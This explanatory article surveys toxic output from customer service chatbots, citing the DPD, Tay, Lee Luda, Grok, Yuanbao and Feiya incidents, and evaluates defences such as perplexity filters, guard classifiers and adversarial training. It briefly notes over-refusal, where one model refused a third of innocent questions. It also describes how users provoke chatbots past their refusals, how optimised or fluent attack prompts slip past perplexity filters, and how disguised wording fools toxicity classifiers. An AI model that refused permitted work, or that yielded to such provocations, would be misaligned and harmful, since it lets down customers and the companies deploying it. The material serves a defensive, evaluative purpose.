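In the best-known customer service incident, in January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel, and it failed to connect Beauchamp to a human. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Beauchamp then asked for a joke and a poem about the chatbot's failings, and finally told it to swear. The chatbot said that it wasn't allowed to, but then did.

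DPD blamed a recent system update and switched off the part of the chatbot responsible, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. The update may have made the reply possible, but Beauchamp provoked it with plain requests, without a gibberish trigger or automated search. The chatbot swore to express enthusiasm about helping him, so the reply was profane but not abusive. Its criticism of DPD, which he had told it to exaggerate, probably embarrassed the company more.

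Users also provoked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into posting racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of Tay's worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, so it is unclear how much of the abuse it learned from them, although people often cite it as an example of such learning.

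The data was at fault in the case of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that Scatter Lab withdrew in January 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, which summarises the findings of the country's privacy regulator, Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of a messaging app. Luda selected its replies from a store of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, which confirms that they were existing sentences. Nobody could have read all 100 million, which would take one person about 16 years without a break at five seconds each.

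When users asked Luda about minorities, it sometimes replied with disgust, according to the AI Incident Database. The questions triggered hateful sentences that real people had written earlier in private chats. Like a chatbot with approved replies, Luda selected its answers from a store of sentences, but its developer had not checked that store properly. Lim reports in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association called for the service's suspension.

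In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Some users were clearly trying to provoke Grok, but the main cause seems to have been an update. xAI said that a change to the code around the model had brought back old instructions, which made Grok imitate the extremist posts it was replying to. The changed code was live for about 16 hours.

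In several incidents in 2026, users apparently did nothing to provoke the chatbot. In January, Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, insulted a user twice within two hours while helping with code, once telling the user to get lost. The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026) reports that the user said the requests contained nothing offensive. Tencent apologised, blamed a rare error in the model's output, and said its logs showed no sign that a human had written the replies, but it didn't explain what caused the error.

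The next month, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image and revised his request several times. The resulting image contained an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. Tencent blamed abnormal output over several turns of conversation, according to TechNode (2026). In both cases, the users had asked for corrections to earlier work before the insults appeared. Long exchanges full of corrections may be risky because the text starts to resemble an argument, but two incidents can't establish that.

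The closest of these cases to customer service involved Feiya, a Chinese accounting app with paying members. A user recorded buying clothes for their father, and the app's chatbot compared them to funeral clothes. The OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026) lists complaints and cancelled memberships among the consequences. The company apologised, blamed a flaw in the model and tightened its content moderation. A word filter would probably have missed the remark, because its words are offensive only when they are about someone's living father.

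News reports are a poor guide to how common each cause of toxic output is. Users who provoke a chatbot often do it to publish the result, while a customer who did nothing to provoke it may just close the window. Companies also choose which explanation to give, and blaming a faulty update sounds more reassuring than admitting that the model sometimes produces toxic text.

### Who reads the insult

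When a user provokes a chatbot into an insult and publishes it, the company bears most of the harm. One post about DPD's chatbot had 800,000 views within 24 hours, according to the BBC. Beauchamp, the user, wasn't hurt and called the exchange entertaining. The damage to the company depends more on how funny or shocking the screenshot is than on how many people the chatbot has insulted.

An innocent customer who receives abuse, like the Feiya user, came for help, may already be upset, and had no reason to expect hostility. Such cases may get little publicity, so a company that measures harm by news coverage will underestimate them.

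Chatbots can also harm people outside the conversation. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, August 2026) reported racist answers in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. A polite question can lead to an answer that insults millions of people, so whether the person asking feels insulted is a poor test of harm.

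Staff are also exposed to toxic replies. A chatbot might insult a courier named in a customer's complaint, and a human agent who takes over the conversation may have to read the abuse and apologise for it. The published attack studies count a toxic reply as one success no matter whom it insults, so they don't measure these effects on staff.

### Does provoked abuse matter if only the provoker sees it?

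One answer is that toxic replies matter very little when a user deliberately provokes them. Someone who spends ten minutes getting a chatbot to swear gets the reply they wanted, much as if they had typed the swearword into a word processor, and other customers won't see it. Strict measures against provocation could also make the chatbot worse for those customers, for instance if it refuses to discuss complaints that quote an insult. On this view, a company should focus on preventing wrong answers, which cost ordinary customers money.

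The company also can't know that only the person who provoked the reply will see it. That person can publish a screenshot that leaves out the messages that led to it. Many chatbots can also do more than answer questions. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, lists looking up orders, updating customer profiles and emailing a copy of the conversation. If users can choose the address for that email, they can provoke an insult and have the company send it to someone else. And if the company later trains its chatbot on the conversation, other customers may get similar replies.

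Getting a chatbot to swear can also expose a more serious weakness, because a chatbot that swears on request may well make promises on request too. DPD's chatbot swore because it followed a user's instruction over the company's. A month earlier, according to the BBC, a car dealership's chatbot had agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar.

The second answer is stronger when a chatbot produces toxic text in response to simple requests, which any annoyed customer could make, than when an attack takes thousands of queries or produces only a rude sentence about the chatbot itself. A company should therefore report two rates of toxic replies from its tests, one for ordinary messages and one for deliberate attacks. A combined rate could fall because the chatbot resists attacks better, even while it insults more customers who sent ordinary messages.

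The two groups overlap. Beauchamp was an ordinary customer until the chatbot failed him, and the ToxicBuddy study found that questions without any toxic words could draw toxic replies from older chatbots. Someone who asks a loaded question may not want an insult in reply.

### From a small rate to many insults

A toxicity rate of 0.03% sounds negligible. The medium-sized BlenderBot had this rate when Si and colleagues sent it non-toxic sentence openings. Over a million conversations with one reply each, it gives

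1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300 toxic replies

With five replies per conversation, the number is 1,500. These figures show the scale but aren't a forecast, because BlenderBot is an old model and sentence openings differ from customers' questions. A well-designed chatbot today could have a much lower rate. But Yuanbao has tens of millions of users a day, and if 20 million got five replies each, even one insult per 100 million replies would mean one a day on average.

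A toxic reply rate of 0.03% is hard to detect before launch. A test with 1,000 replies has a 74% chance (0.9997^1000) of finding no toxic ones, and a test with 10,000 replies has a 5% chance. A company therefore needs about 10,000 clean replies to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, and the test messages have to resemble what customers write.

Reducing the rate of toxic replies helps customers more than it helps the company's reputation. Suppose each of the 300 recipients has a 1% chance of publishing the reply. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. If the company halves the number to 150, it spares 150 people, but the chance of a public incident falls only to 78%.

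### How often customers swear at chatbots

Customers aren't always polite, so a test that uses only polite messages will probably underestimate how often a chatbot produces toxic text. The company Searchable analysed millions of anonymous messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot within the year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory. A survey by Tidio, which sells chatbots, found that most people had sworn at or insulted one at least once, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. The two results are compatible, since Tidio asked about people's whole lives rather than one year, and what people remember may differ from what they typed.

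Companies can influence the cause of most of this hostility. 葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of hostile messages in the Searchable study came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. The chatbots solved the user's problem in 24% of conversations with insults and 35% of those without. People are more likely to insult a chatbot when the conversation is already going badly, so this difference doesn't show that insults make chatbots less helpful.

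The study covered general assistants, so the rate for company chatbots could be higher or lower. Someone with a missing parcel has more reason to be angry than someone planning a holiday, but may also write more carefully because the company has their name and address.

A small number of hostile conversations can produce a large share of a chatbot's toxic replies. Suppose 2% of a million conversations turn hostile, and the chatbot gives a toxic reply in 1% of these and 0.03% of the rest. The hostile conversations then produce 200 toxic replies and the other 980,000 produce 294, so 2% of the conversations account for about 40% of the toxic replies. The hostile users are mostly dissatisfied customers, not attackers, and an insult from the chatbot is likely to make their complaint worse.

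### What an insult does to customers' trust

Only 27% of customers would give a chatbot another chance after a bad experience, according to Gartner (2026), a research company that surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March. If this applied to the 300 recipients of toxic replies, about 219 would avoid the chatbot, though they might still buy from the company.

The 27% is weak evidence about how many customers a toxic reply would drive away. The survey asked about bad experiences in general, most of which probably involve useless answers. An insult could well put people off more, though some might find it funny. People also don't always do what they say in surveys. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a company's chatbot if it had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help.

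Access to a human probably limits the damage. Gartner found that 87% of customers consider this access essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service. In an August 2026 release, Gartner adds that the option to switch to a human was the most common thing that might change the minds of people unwilling to deal with AI. Access to a human might also prevent some provocations, since Beauchamp began experimenting with DPD's chatbot only after it failed to connect him to someone.

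### Who is legally responsible for the reply?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements concerns a wrong answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt in 2022. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the airline's web page ruled out refunds for completed travel. Air Canada refused the refund and offered a $200 voucher, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

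In Moffatt v. Air Canada, which Moffatt won in 2024, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the information on it, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

This reasoning makes it hard for a company to blame an insult on its chatbot, though other courts don't have to follow it. But an insult isn't unlawful just because the company is responsible for it. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him false information and he had lost money by relying on it. An insulted customer usually hasn't relied on the insult, so they would need other grounds. Depending on the country, these could include defamation, if the chatbot makes a false and damaging claim about a real person, or discrimination,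 if it treats customers worse because of their ethnicity or religion.

A customer who provoked a toxic reply would probably have a weaker claim against the company than one who asked an ordinary question. The provocation matters less when the reply defames someone else, because that person didn't provoke it.

Scatter Lab got into legal trouble over where Luda's sentences came from. South Korea's privacy regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won on the company for unlawfully using people's private chats, as Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports. In June 2025, a Seoul court ruled on a class action over the same data, and the case is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. A company that takes its chatbot's replies from old customer chats therefore risks sending out private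 information as well as insults, and the private information may be the greater legal risk.

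## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Checking each reply before the customer sees it is probably the most useful single defence for a chatbot that writes its own replies. Toxic replies are rare, so the check will usually block more harmless replies than toxic ones. How much harm this does depends largely on what the company does with a blocked reply. Screening customers' messages catches gibberish triggers but few other attacks. Training the model makes toxic replies rarer but doesn't rule them out.

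### Screening the customer's message

Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is, offers a cheap way to spot the gibberish triggers from gradient searches. But it depends on the average log-probability per token, so a long message can hide a short trigger. Suppose 24 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 40 come before a six-token trigger with a perplexity of ten million, roughly the values that Mehrabi and colleagues measured. The average is

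(24 × ln 40 + 6 × ln 10,000,000) / 30 = 6.17

which gives the whole message a perplexity of about 480. A filter with a limit of 1,000 would let it through. A windowed filter, which measures short stretches of the message separately, would catch it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG, the random-swap search described earlier. Here, GCG produced strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests. At most 1% of the attacks passed the plain filter on any of five models, and none passed the windowed one. However, the filters also flagged 6% and 9% of normal instructions. The team considers that too many to reject outright and suggests checking flagged messages further instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code,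 web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity. Order numbers and tracking links in customers' messages might cause the same problem.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for triggers that are both effective and probable as text. When Jain and colleagues tried this, GCG's attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attacks then worked hardly better than the bare requests. Newer methods produce fluent attacks that still work. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks.

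In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 attacks from five methods with 1,012 harmless prompts. A random attack had higher perplexity than a random harmless prompt 46% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. This is partly because they chose harmless prompts with about the same perplexity as the fluent attacks.

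Their own detector uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. For each token of the message, it calculates how far the entropy lies above or below the usual level in the company's own instructions to the model. This deviation z updates a running total:

W = max(0, previous W + z)

If z takes the values 0.5, −1, 1, 1 and 1, the total goes 0.5, 0, 1, 2, 3. A brief spike in z fades from the total, while a lasting rise sets off the alarm. On a small Llama 2 model, the detector ranked attacks above harmless prompts 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the best windowed filter. The detector needs the model's token probabilities, which a company that rents a model may not receive.

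None of these filters would have stopped the DPD customer's plain requests or ToxicBuddy's ordinary-looking questions. A toxicity classifier on incoming messages would catch openly hostile ones but would also block angry customers with a real complaint.

### Changing the model itself

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good answers, already makes the model less toxic. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They drew 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores fell from 0.62 before instruction tuning to 0.33 after it for toxic prompts, and from 0.25 to 0.09 for non-toxic prompts.

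Refusal training adds examples of requests that the model should decline. It can make a model refuse too often, and Dream, one of the masked diffusion models in the studies above, refused a third of a set of innocent questions even without an added defence. The training helps only if the model treats a message as something to refuse, so a loaded question about a social group may still get an insulting answer.

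One common detoxification method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to prefer a harmless continuation to a toxic one. *Optimus* uses the same formula to repair a poisoned chatbot. Waldis and colleagues examined how this training changes a model internally. They used linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a text's toxicity score from the numbers in one layer of the network. If the predictions are accurate, the layer contains information about toxicity. In ordinary models, the predictions for the prompt's toxicity correlated with the true scores at up to 0.83 and were best in the first third of the layers.

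DPO made the models less toxic, but it also made the probes' predictions substantially worse, especially in the upper layers. The probes even got worse at predicting prompt length, which is unrelated to toxicity, so DPO had removed more than the tendency to write insults.

This loss could matter because the less toxic models in the study generally contained more information about the toxicity of the prompt. It makes sense that a model has to recognise abuse to answer it calmly. When the team skipped single layers of an OLMo model, its output usually became more toxic. They take this as evidence that the information prevents toxic output, but the evidence is fairly weak because skipping a layer also damages many other things. The study also didn't measure whether detoxified models give worse answers, so a company that detoxifies a model should compare the old and new versions on ordinary customer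 questions, including complaints that quote an insult.

### How a guard classifier checks a reply

A guard classifier reads the reply, often together with the customer's message, and estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. The system blocks the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. BERT-style models suit this job because they read the whole text in both directions at once and return a label in a single pass. A guard built on an autoregressive model generates its verdict as text, and some generate their reasoning first.

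In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model with and without written reasoning to test whether the reasoning helps. Both versions had an F1 score of 81.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LeanGuard, a BERT-style guard a third of the Llama model's size, scored 82.9 and needed about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes another BERT-style guard, 23 to 90 times smaller than its competitors but within 1.7 points of the best one at judging users' messages.

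An F1 score doesn't tell a company how many good replies it will lose. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is toxic, and a guard catches 95% of the toxic replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Of 100,000 replies, 100 are toxic, and the guard blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 good ones, or about 11 for each toxic reply it stops. In general, the number of good replies lost per toxic reply stopped is

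f × (1 − r) / (c × r)

where r is the share of replies that are toxic, c the share of those that the guard catches, and f the share of good replies that it blocks.

| Toxic replies per 10,000 | Toxic replies caught | Good replies blocked | Good replies lost per toxic reply stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 44.8% | 1% | 22.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 1% | 35.1 |

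The 44.8% in the third row is the share of harmful texts LeanGuard caught in Na's tests, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The reasoning guard caught only 10.1% at that setting, because its estimates were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold. These tests covered many kinds of harmful text, so the rates for insults alone could be better or worse, but the 95% in the example looks optimistic.

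Blocking 11 good replies for each toxic one is unacceptable if the customer then gets an error message, but tolerable if the chatbot writes another draft, which causes a short delay.

### How fast and how reliable are current guards?

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) trained two sizes of Ettin, the BERT-style model family from *Seq vs Seq*, as guards. It compared them with Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard, on about 43,000 replies from four recent models under attack. It measured the guards' delays separately, on the same hardware.

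| Guard | Median delay | Harmful replies missed | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 16 ms | 42% | 52% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 20 ms | 15% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 917 ms | 66% | 44% |

The speed difference is clear, but the error rates are less certain because, according to the paper, the correct labels came from the benchmarks' prompts and nobody labelled the individual replies. The attacks also sought dangerous help rather than insults. The smaller Ettin missed half the harmful replies when an attacker split a request into innocent-looking parts, because it checked only the last exchange. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend small guards as a first filter, followed by a slower model.

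*GLiNER Guard* (2026) proposes the same arrangement and notes that large guards are still better at judging replies, ambiguous cases and other languages. If a small guard takes 16 milliseconds and sends the most doubtful 10% of replies to one that takes 917, the average delay is 16 + 0.1 × 917, or about 108 milliseconds. However, the second guard can't catch an insult that the first one passes with high confidence.

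A guard that detects dangerous requests well may still be poor at detecting toxicity. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 98 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but only 51 on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. Guards also differ widely. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 82% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B wrongly flagged about as many harmless prompts but caught fewer than half of the harmful ones. A company should therefore test a guard on its own customers' messages and its own chatbot's replies before relying on it.

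### Training a guard against disguised insults

Small changes in wording can fool toxicity classifiers. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and altered single characters in offensive tweets. About 72% of the tweets they attacked then got past a BERT classifier.

Adversarial training reduces this weakness. The developer generates disguised insults, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. When Bespalov and colleagues used examples from a single attack, the success rate fell to between 11% and 22%, and accuracy on ordinary tweets didn't fall. With examples from five other attacks, the success rate fell to between 6% and 8%, but the classifier's F1 on ordinary tweets dropped from 73 to 69. The five attacks also changed words or characters, so the classifier may be less effective against a very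 different disguise.

Disguising a toxic text automatically can remove the insult altogether, for example by turning "incompetent" into "capable". In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) filtered 937,000 disguised texts down to 265,000, of which people judged about 94% to be toxic. They also altered harmless texts until other classifiers mistook them for toxic. The table shows how existing classifiers did on both kinds of text.

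| Classifier | Disguised toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22% | 33% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 77% | 3% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 9% | 60% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic texts but also flagged most of the harmless ones, so it is misleading to judge a guard only by the attacks it stops. The tests used older versions of the guards and unusually difficult texts.

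Adversarial training can make this trade-off worse. Zhu and colleagues trained two BERT-style classifiers on disguised toxic texts alone, and then on a balanced mix that also included altered harmless texts.

| Classifier | Added training texts | Disguised toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75% | 56% |
| DistilBERT | Toxic | 15% | 75% |
| DistilBERT | Toxic and harmless | 16% | 53% |
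| Detoxify | None | 54% | 2% |
| Detoxify | Toxic | 23% | 23% |
| Detoxify | Toxic and harmless | 23% | 4% |

With only toxic examples, the classifiers probably learned to treat odd wording as a sign of abuse. The harmless examples corrected most of that, and F1 on ordinary comments changed by less than two points. Detoxify's percentages in the last column seem to come from 126 texts, so the difference between 2% and 4% is about three texts.

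Disguised wording is a bigger problem for a guard that checks customers' messages than for one that checks the model's replies. An attacker can disguise every word of their own message, but to get a disguised insult past a guard on replies, they have to make the model write the insult in disguised form.

### Harmless messages that look toxic

A guard may flag a customer's complaint that a driver called them a slur, simply because the message contains the slur. Research on false alarms hasn't covered this case well. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard, a small jailbreak detector from Meta, flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts on average, but 2.5% in a test set of harmless prompts that look harmful. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for messages that combine images and text, which flagged 18% of harmless queries with alarming wording, the best result in the comparison.

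Customers who mention a minority group face a similar risk, since toxicity classifiers have a record of mistaking such groups' names for abuse. Checking only the reply should harm both kinds of customer less than blocking their messages. A good reply to the complaint about the driver can apologise without repeating the slur, which leaves nothing for the guard to flag. A guard that checks the message and reply together might still block it.

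### Limiting what the chatbot can do

A chatbot that sends only replies approved by staff won't produce new insults and adds little delay, but it can't answer a question that nobody foresaw. A company could use approved replies for complaints, bereavements and accusations against staff, where a badly worded answer does most harm, and let the model write freely about opening hours.

Narrowing a chatbot's scope removes some easy ways to provoke it. A parcel company's chatbot doesn't need to write poems or jokes, and DPD's would probably have attracted less attention if it had refused to write them. A narrow scope doesn't prevent insults in conversations about the company's own business, such as the Feiya app's remark about a customer's purchase. Scope limits in the model's instructions are also weaker than limits in the surrounding program, because a customer may persuade the model to ignore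 its instructions.

Handing the conversation to a person stops further abuse from the chatbot, but it takes staff time. In the example with 100,000 replies, if every blocked reply led to a handover, staff would take over 1,094 times, nearly always because of a false alarm. If the chatbot wrote a second draft before any handover, and the guard blocked second drafts at the same rate as first ones, only about 12 handovers would remain. The real number would be higher, because a message that causes one false alarm may well cause another.

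| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Delay | Harm to legitimate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Gibberish triggers | Fluent provocations | Short | Flags some normal messages, perhaps those with codes or links |
| Training the model | Many toxic replies, especially to mild messages | Many replies to toxic messages | None | Needless refusals, possible loss of ability |
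| Small guard on replies | Many toxic replies | Harm spread over several turns | About 20 ms | May block replies about abuse or minorities |
| Large guard on replies | Some difficult cases that small guards miss | Varies widely by guard | About 0.5 to 1 second | Same risk as a small guard |
| Approved replies only | Newly written insults | Offensive or misplaced stored replies | Very short | Leaves unusual questions unanswered |
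| Handover to a person | Further abuse from the chatbot | Abuse already sent | Waiting time for staff | Little, if staff are available |

For a chatbot that generates open-ended text, a sensible defence is to combine a well-trained model with a small guard model that checks every reply. If the guard model flags a reply, the chatbot generates another, and if that is also flagged, it goes to a person. Perplexity screening takes little compute, so it is reasonable to add, but only to flag messages for closer inspection.

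### Testing before release

Companies can automate part of the testing with garak, a free program from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It sends a model many kinds of attack prompts, including some from RealToxicityPrompts, and uses automatic detectors to judge the replies. Companies should test the complete chatbot, including its instructions, documents and guard, because the model alone may behave differently. They should also have people read a sample of the results to catch the detectors' mistakes.

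The test also needs real complaints, rude messages and multi-turn conversations. DPD and xAI both blamed updates for their chatbots' behaviour, which is a good reason to repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions or the code around it.

The company can use a separate set of harmless messages to measure how often the defences wrongly block customers. The set should include messages that quote abuse, and pairs of messages that differ only in the name of a social group. If the chatbot answers one message of a pair and blocks the other, the name is probably the cause. If it blocks none of 200 harmless messages, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of wrongful blocks on similar messages is below 1.5%, because 0.985^200 is just under 0.05.
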